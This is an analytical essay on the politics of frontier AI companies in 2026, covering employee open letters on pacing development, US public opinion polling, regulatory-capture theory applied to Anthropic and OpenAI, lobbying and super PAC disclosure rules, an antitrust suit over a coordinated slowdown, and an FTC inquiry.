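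The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was larger and less rebellious. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening. The total soon passed 1,200. The letter called for the tools for a slowdown to be built internationally, but not for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

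Amodei signed the letter, as did several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their bosses. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

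The sharpest contrast was at Meta, where chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed but Zuckerberg has stayed out of this year's calls for a slowdown. At OpenAI, the staff protest over president Greg Brockman's political donations had ended only weeks earlier, so some signers had recently objected to how he tried to influence the law. They now agreed with the company's leaders about the technology.

Some officials trust AI employees no more than they trust executives. The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September set off a new round of demands for AI laws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. A thousand more signatures from the same companies are unlikely to persuade people who already think the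 warnings are a sales technique.

### Did the campaigns cause the distrust?

Most of the increase in concern about AI that Pew measured had happened by August 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed and before OpenAI or Anthropic spent much on lobbyists. Years of lobbying, election money and contradictory interviews therefore don't explain the increase very well. The executives' warnings could have contributed, since the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction both appeared in the first half of 2023. But tens of millions of people were trying ChatGPT in the same months, and polls can't separate the effects of the two.

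Annenberg's survey allows a closer test because Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. In between, AI super PACs spent millions of dollars for and against Bores, and OpenAI and Anthropic were constantly in the news. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, also too small a change to mean much.

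Opposition to new local data centres rose quickly, from 49% in the first survey wave to 61% in the second. It grew by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, and frequent AI users were almost as opposed as non-users. Concern about AI's environmental effects has also grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

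Voters acted on this in November, when they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B. Places that hold such votes are not typical, because campaigners tend to force a vote where they expect to win. But about two-thirds of Americans told Ipsos in October that they opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, so opposition was not limited to those places.

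Annenberg's results also count against the idea that data centres caused the distrust of AI, at least over those four months, since opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while opinion of AI did not change. People can evidently object to a noisy building that may raise their electricity bill without changing their minds about AI. The survey did not measure trust in the companies that build data centres, which I would expect to have fallen.

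The partisan gap in company reputations is the best evidence that the industry's political conduct has affected how the public sees it. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia courted the Trump administration, and their scores among Democrats and Republicans moved apart. Anthropic, which fought the administration in court, has almost equal scores in the two groups. Democrats have also become more negative about AI since the change of administration, which could explain part of the gap. A randomised survey could test the effect of AI donations by telling only some voters which candidates the donors support.

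When people rate particular dangers, they put everyday ones first. In Annenberg's summer wave, 69% expected AI to harm privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% employment. In October, 73% told Ipsos they saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk to many jobs. Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In the winter wave, 29% were worried about losing work or hours to AI, though the figure was 44% among those aged 30 to 49. Concern about electricity prices is lower than the data centre votes might suggest, with 38% expecting AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs and 26% unsure.

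Safety incidents may have added to the fear of hacking, but most people in Engagious's August groups had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents seem to have changed lawmakers' minds more than voters'.

Huang has blamed the backlash on "doomers" spreading a negative story, according to Futurism's *Does Not Computer*. Extinction ranked last among the dangers Ipsos asked about, so he is probably wrong about why most people object to AI. None of these lists included lobbying or political money, so they can't show how much either bothers the public.

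Opinion also varies by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that majorities in most of the 30-plus countries it covers think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in South-East Asia were the most optimistic and the most willing to trust their governments to regulate AI. People there use many of the same products from the same companies but have seen much less of those companies' political campaigns, so the comparison fits either explanation.

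### Warnings from speakers people distrust

An executive's warning can affect people even if they don't trust the executive. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked people about Musk's statement that AI is an existential danger. The warning resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. The poll also presented a forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The most common reaction was fear, and some people called for regulation.

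The poll had no comparison group, so it can't show that the warnings raised support for rules. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, which had one, bad news about AI raised support for regulation regardless of who delivered it. That is enough for an executive who only wants Congress to act. Helping to write the law is harder, because people may accept an executive's warning but want somebody else to deal with the problem.

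Support for slowing down or regulating AI is already high. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Only 8% told Annenberg in the summer that the government had regulated AI too much.

The industry's argument about China has made less headway. Only 5% of people in the winter wave of Annenberg's survey thought AI would have a positive effect on US competition with China, and 43% expected a negative one. Some of that 43% may have meant that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

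The public is closer to the companies than to their critics on who should lead AI regulation. When Annenberg asked, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. Democrats favored federal leadership more than Republicans did. The question did not mention overriding state laws, and people who want Washington to lead may still want their own state to be able to pass stricter rules.

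## Is this regulatory capture, useful expertise or sincere warning?

Critics of AI companies often accuse them of regulatory capture, but they can mean opposite things by it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it because the company wanted more rules. Many academics accuse the wider industry of it for wanting fewer rules. Both complaints could be fair, but they need different evidence.

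### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash subsidies, control over who can enter the market, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought control over entry was usually worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it.

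Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s. He found that the limits were tighter in states where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks competed hardest with railways. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in his article.

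Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They define capture as regulation that repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture should therefore show three things:

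1. A model of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

A motive isn't enough to prove regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it only shows what one person with a stake in the outcome predicted.

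They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Under weak capture, the industry has made the rules worse, but they still do more good than harm. People who allege capture in AI often go on to recommend having no rules, which follows only if the capture is strong.

Capture can also mean weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think most plausible cases in recent decades are of this kind. Their examples include federal agencies that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks before the 2008 financial crisis, a dispute similar to the current one over preemption of state AI laws. They are more reluctant to call it capture when elected legislators remove a rule than when an agency does, because voters can hold legislators to account.

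The first part of the test is the hardest to meet for AI. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that researchers could read the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for medicines, but there is no comprehensive federal AI statute. Another problem is that the third part excludes any company that sincerely believes its favourite rule is good for everyone, even if the rule turns out to be bad for everyone else, because the company has not knowingly worked against the public interest.

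### What researchers have found

The most careful study of the subject is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

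| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Paying for research or supplying the computing power for it | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the flattering parts | 9 |
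| Status | Officials deferring to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, shared events and close ties with journalists | 7 |

The counts show in how many interviews a channel was considered important, not how much it changed policy. Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews, a number that would surely be higher now that AI super PACs have taken part in an election.

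Agenda-setting can be subtle. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they will always know more than the people questioning them. Others said that companies host workshops that frame which harms officials should worry about. An employee of a European think tank attributed chief executives' influence to politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

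Most interviewees feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry made little sense when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI had not yet been captured. Their caution was reasonable, because they named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, and it is hard to say that policy has departed from the public interest when experts disagree about what that is.

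Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They base this on press reports, including TIME's account of OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so their claim doesn't independently support that account.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 tactics and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 25 that the researchers collected and 75 that they sampled from Reuters. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

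The study is more useful as a catalogue than as a measurement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected and 3% of the Reuters sample, so the result depends heavily on who picks the articles. Two people read each article separately before comparing notes. They chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of tactics also includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, which may be wrong without being capture. The study acknowledges that it can't link any tactic to a change in the rules, but it still concludes that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Its data don't support that conclusion.

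*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) is the first large study of what companies write to US agencies about AI. It covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations and uses language models to extract every source the comments cited. Universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence.

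Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of capture through public comments alone, and they think this result conflicts with the industry's demands for "evidence-based" policy. But counting citations misses information that only companies have, such as unpublished test results, which an executive can mention in a meeting without citing anything. The business group also includes companies of every kind, so its results are weak evidence about the few that train frontier models.

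### Fear as a barrier to entry

Sacks's accusation was a reply to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). On 14 October 2025 Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

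The accusation of regulatory capture has a serious argument behind it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that frontier developers would have great influence over any central AI regulator, even without corruption. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose incomes AI threatens could also capture the regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers in a hurry know how little they know, so they turn to experts, most of whom work for the dominant companies.

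Even a good safety rule can favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the later views of Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. Big drug companies can afford to prove a new medicine safe much more easily than small ones can, and many smaller American banks closed after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded a week after Sacks's post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also said that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to restrict sales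 to companies under Chinese control, and that doing so had cost it significant revenue. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side.

The two men had the argument again in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on his podcast. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones. Sacks said that any AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait in line while China went ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite all the rules on running one. The comparison only partly supports Amodei, because a restaurant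 costs far less to start than a frontier AI company. Amodei accepts that the cost of computing power tends to concentrate the industry. But if that cost is already such a large barrier, a duty to publish a safety plan adds very little to it.

The exemption doesn't fully answer the charge. Stigler noticed that politics tends to treat small firms generously even when an industry gets what it wants. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. Medium-sized firms probably have the most to fear from AI rules. If complying with a safety law cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just reached California's threshold, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose sales were running at about $65 billion a year in August. Companies that let anyone download their models have a separate worry,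 since they can't monitor or withdraw a model once other people have copies.

Sacks's charge still fails the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Scott Wiener introduced his first AI safety bill before Anthropic began negotiating over it, and Anthropic endorsed his second only three weeks before it became law. Many of the other state bills of 2025 dealt with subjects unrelated to Anthropic's warnings, such as child safety.

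Anthropic's position on chips looks more like the behaviour Stigler described. He counted tariffs as a way of controlling entry, and export controls do something similar by making it harder for Chinese developers to compete. Sacks could hardly make that argument, because he wanted American chips to become the world's standard. He is also a venture capitalist, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they often come from companies and investors that would benefit from fewer rules.

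### Safety talk as a way to avoid law

Other critics think the companies' concern about safety is mostly a substitute for regulation. They argue that when a company announces its own policy or signs a voluntary commitment, officials conclude that somebody responsible is in charge, and the pressure for a binding law fades. One think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's safety policy and the White House commitments of 2023 in effect set the agenda for regulation. When binding rules do arrive, they may require little more than the companies already do. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, which tracks company positions, suggests that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were too weak to make much difference, though experts its author trusts were more optimistic.

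The same author suspects that companies oppose regulation more in private than in public, but this is a guess because the post relies on public information. The leaked and published documents, including OpenAI's 2022 white paper for the European Commission and Anthropic's draft federal bill, are better evidence.

OpenAI defends its advocacy mainly by arguing that rules should be uniform. That explains why it welcomed a New York law that ended up close to California's, but not why it supported the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes, since states could all have had the same rules without that protection. But a company that only wanted to delay regulation would have had little reason to endorse four California bills in September 2026, unless the Hugging Face break-in had made resistance too embarrassing.

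### Expertise and early conviction

The companies' defenders point out that governments don't know enough about AI. In their study of regulatory capture, Wei and colleagues accept that regulators need technical information from the industry and that some industry participation is desirable. A former congressional staffer told them about a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former officials who had fought cybercrime. When these employees came to Congress, they offered a mixture of useful information and points that suited the exchange. Lawmakers can't easily separate the two. Governments could reduce the problem by employing more experts of their own, though they would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

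Defenders can also point out that some executives were worried about AI before they had AI companies to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post he said governments should regulate its development. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while he was a researcher at Google, more than four years before he co-founded Anthropic.

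These dates are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to advertise their chatbots, but much weaker evidence about the rules they now ask for. An executive can sincerely fear AI for years and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the version of a safety law that costs the company least. A policy analyst who spoke to Wei and colleagues believed that some companies cared about public safety. A think tank leader agreed that some support was genuine, but said that more self-interested companies could co-opt it.

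### Telling the explanations apart

Sincerity is impossible to observe directly, but the three explanations predict different behaviour.

| What to observe | If fear is a barrier to entry | If safety talk is for delay | If the warning is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the proposed rules bind | Rivals and newcomers more than the speaker | Nobody much, or not yet | The speaker at least as much as its rivals |
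| What the company asks for in private | The same strict rules | Weaker rules than in public | The same strict rules |
| When the company holds the position | While it is ahead | Until a strong bill might pass | Even when it costs sales or political favour |

If a company makes the same requests in private as in public, that would rule out delay as its motive, but the company could still be either sincere or trying to shut out competitors. To tell which, it is more useful to know whom the rule would bind and what the company lost by supporting it.

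Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 best fits a sincere warning, because it set the company against the White House and most of its own industry, though the transparency law it wanted instead would have required little change at Anthropic. Its leaked bill of October 2026 better fits an attempt to delay regulation, because the bill's court procedure would have made it hard to stop a dangerous model, although the company says it was looking for wording that could pass. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, as would be expected if he wanted to raise barriers to competitors. But he also asked senators to spare small companies, and OpenAI had recently asked the EU for lighter treatment, which a company trying to raise barriers everywhere would not do.

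None of these three cases passes Carpenter and Moss's full test, because the moratorium, the leaked bill and the licensing agency never became law. The best candidate is the European Commission's confidentiality clause on data centres, which nearly copied wording proposed by Microsoft and DigitalEurope. The shift in policy and the industry's part in it are clear, but it is still unclear whether the secrecy harms the public interest. Carpenter's idea of looking to existing statutes could settle that, because a ruling that struck the clause down would mean it departed from what legislators had already decided.

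### Who is left out

Arguments about capture usually treat the developers as the industry, but most companies affected by AI law only use AI. On 19 November 2026, seven of them launched America's AI Deployer Council: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They said in an open letter that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*).

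John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave two examples of what it wants to change. AI developers have to report safety incidents to regulators, but not to the businesses that may still be relying on the model. The council also worries about what happens if a model suddenly goes offline after an incident, because its members have built AI into important systems. Anthropic's customers had already lost access to two models in June.

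The first request would improve the law, and developers have a reason to resist it, since they would have to tell customers about faults. The second is harder to judge. An airline can fairly ask for some warning before a model is withdrawn, but a long notice period would also protect a developer whose model had become dangerous. The council's members also want to make a stronger public case for AI's benefits, so on some questions they will probably help the developers' lobbyists.

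It is also a little strange for JPMorgan and General Motors to complain that Washington ignores them, when small businesses use the same models and have no council. A European think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Birhane and colleagues cite a similar imbalance in New York Times coverage of AI, where one analysis found that technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society groups 6%.

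Many individuals take part in federal consultations. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452 that were too short to analyse, about 80% of them from individuals. Among the remaining comments, those from individuals cited fewer sources than those from any other group. Someone who has lost work to an AI system may understand that harm better than any company does, but is unlikely to have data to submit. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

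## What do the law and company rules limit or reveal?

Outsiders rely heavily on legally required disclosures to check whether an AI company asks for the same rules in private as in public. American law requires a fair amount of disclosure about paid lobbyists and the largest election donors, but much less about what a chief executive tells a president in private conversation.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

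Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client or employer on lobbying over any three months. The U.S. Code defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication to a covered official about a law, regulation, executive order, contract, licence or nomination. Covered officials include the president, White House staff, members of Congress and their aides.

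Preparation and research count towards the 20% threshold, but a person has to meet every part of the definition of a lobbyist. The U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15% of her time on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25% but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.

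The act also lists 19 exceptions to what counts as a lobbying contact, several of which suit famous executives. Speeches, articles, broadcast interviews and testimony to a congressional committee are all exempt. So are written answers to an official's request for specific information, and comments that a company files when an agency asks the public for views. Most of these exceptions make sense because the communication is already public. The exception for official advisory committees is harder to justify. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang sit on a White House advisory council on AI, and if it operates under the federal law on such committees, what they tell officials there doesn't count as lobbying.

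The exceptions are limited because work that supports a later lobbying contact still counts towards the 20%. An executive who spends weeks on interviews and hearings as part of a campaign that also includes private meetings could, in principle, qualify as a lobbyist. But the company counts the hours itself. The officials who receive the filings can question them, but only the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia can enforce the act.

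### A dinner with the president

Suppose a chief executive works 60 hours a week, or 780 hours in a quarter. To meet the 20% test, the executive would have to spend 156 of those hours lobbying, about 12 a week. The executive spends three hours at dinner with the president and asks for an export licence. Two later meetings, some phone calls and the preparation bring the total to 20 hours, or 2.6% of the quarter. The executive is therefore not a lobbyist under the 20% test, even though the dinner was a lobbying contact and may have been the company's most important one all year.

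The company probably employs other people who are lobbyists, so it files a quarterly report anyway. That report names only the employees who acted as lobbyists and lists only the parts of government they contacted. Its total should include the cost of the executive's time, because the 20% test determines who must register, not which expenses a registered company reports. On a salary of $1 million, 20 hours cost about $6,400. Companies round their totals to the nearest $10,000, so the dinner might not change the reported total.

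The public learned about Huang's April 2025 dinner at Mar-a-Lago from reporters, not lobbying filings. The same gap in disclosure may explain why Anthropic's second-quarter filing listed defence procurement but no contact with the Defense Department. Executives and lawyers may have handled the company's dispute with the department, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts communications with an agency about a court case the agency is responsible for.

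Two companies that did identical work could also report different spending totals. A company may choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes lobbying state governments and appealing to the public but covers fewer executive branch officials.

### Donors behind nonprofits

Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. The nonprofit's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had barred the use of its money in elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors whose names voters could not look up.

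The finding was awkward for a group that listed accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the group's super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common in Washington. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that at least $26 million behind a group of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit only weeks old.

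Leading the Future, the network that wants lighter rules, was more open about its funding. Its super PACs had named their donors, and its nonprofit, Build American AI, was not paying for them. Transformer noted one exception, a $100,000 donation from an entity called Perplex AI. The AI search company Perplexity used this separate entity because it is a government contractor, and contractors may not give to federal campaigns.

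Super PACs can also legally hide their donors from primary voters by forming shortly before the vote, since their first donor lists may not be due until afterward. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes a group called Lead Left that did this while advertising in Democratic primaries.

Making a political contribution in someone else's name is illegal. In *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Scheme Funneled Over $2.5 Million to PACs* (2024), Campaign Legal Center accused unknown people of using an obscure Delaware corporation to do that. That case did not involve AI money. The allegation about the Delaware companies in the AI industry's campaign concerns who received the money, not who gave it.

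### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. American Mission, the network's Republican arm, reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group. Think Big, its Democratic arm, reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants.

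Campaign Legal Center (2026) argued in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 5 May that the two companies were shells. The payments then stood at about $10.5 million. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. Lantern had no other known clients, and Summit Ridge had only one, American Mission's Florida offshoot. Yet the super PACs reported buying polling, television advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting from them. Think Big sent Lantern 96.8% of its total spending.

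Federal law requires a super PAC to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. But in 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list the subcontractors its media firm paid, because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated with it at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Summit Ridge and Lantern, and that the super PACs therefore have to name whoever did the work.

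The FEC has sometimes enforced the rule when campaigns paid through a middleman. Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid for automated phone calls through his media firm because he didn't want to reveal the supplier's links to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC settled the case in 2002. Jenkins admitted what he had done, and his media firm had no other part in the calls, whereas nobody has yet shown whom Summit Ridge and Lantern paid or who owns them.

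A footnote in the complaint also cites an opposing view from 2022, when three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar case. They argued that a committee has to name a subcontractor only if the first recipient merely passes the money on. Under that reading, Lantern could be a legitimate general contractor if it chose and supervised the people making the adverts. Campaign Legal Center calls the reading legally flawed and was challenging that dismissal in court. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, and did not respond to The Intercept.

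The evidence that these are not ordinary vendors seems strong to me, though the legal conclusion is less certain. The complaint probably overstates the investors' funding of the network. Its figure of more than $125 million seems to count $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz twice, once as a gift from the firm and once as a gift from its founders. The error doesn't affect the argument about vendors.

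The consultants' hidden names could matter to voters. They usually work for one party, so some may not want candidates to know they work for a network that backs both. Campaign Legal Center also suggests that vendors feared bad publicity from working against AI rules. More seriously, a super PAC could coordinate illegally with a candidate through a shared consultant, and outsiders can't check for that without knowing who the consultants are.

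The FEC won't settle the question soon. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. In May, the Washington news site NOTUS reported that the FEC had lacked them for more than a year and had a backlog of hundreds of cases. It still lacked them in late October. The network had little reason to stop using the two companies after the complaint, and continued to use them.

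### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Executives who speak together can face claims under competition law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, in federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, making subscriptions worth less.

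The plaintiffs allege that most of the agreement was made on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis each publicly said they agreed. They also allege that the coordination began months earlier, according to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026). They will need evidence of that earlier coordination, because the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, punishes agreements and not similar opinions. A company doesn't break the Act by pausing on its own, as OpenAI did when it halted a rollout on 28 September.

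US antitrust law allows companies to lobby for laws that would hurt their competitors. This rule is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1950s, railways in the eastern United States hired a publicity firm to turn the public and politicians against heavy trucks, and the firm passed off some of its work as that of independent groups. Truckers sued, and in 1961 the court ruled that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even when the campaign is deceptive and meant to damage a rival. In 1965 it applied the same rule to the mine workers' union and large coal companies, which had lobbied the labour secretary for a minimum wage that small mines could barely afford.

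The antitrust exemption for petitioning the government protects the AI executives' joint letters, their lunch with the G7 leaders and almost everything else they have asked governments to do. It offers much less protection for a private agreement to slow AI development until governments act. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, although its aim was a change in the law. In 1978, the Court had rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would make buildings less safe. AI companies would probably need a stronger defense than the argument that competition itself is dangerous.

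The subscribers seem to have planned for the Noerr-Pennington defence. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Amodei agrees with him about the danger but not about who should deal with it.

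Amodei wrote in his essay that the government did not need to take part in safety talks between laboratories but would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman welcomed a federal framework but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. They may have meant different things. Sharing test results or methods of containing a model rarely restricts competition, so Altman is probably right about that kind of work. A joint limit on how fast models improve is much closer to an agreement to restrict output, so Amodei's caution looks justified there.

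A waiver from the administration would not have stopped this lawsuit. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them, but private plaintiffs can still sue and claim triple damages. Only Congress can remove that risk, so the attempt to put an exemption in the defence bill mattered more than any assurance from the White House.

### Safety claims and share sales

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The inquiry reportedly began in the summer and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.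 Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

A subpoena is a request for evidence, so neither company has been accused of anything yet. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The FTC could check a claim like "Our model can't leave its test environment", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

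Free speech law protects political argument more strongly than advertising, and a chief executive's interview can be both. In the late 1990s Nike defended its factories against accusations of sweatshop labour, partly in letters to newspapers and university officials. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that an activist could sue over those statements as false advertising. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. If an AI executive tells a newspaper that a product is safe, a court might therefore treat the remark as advertising.

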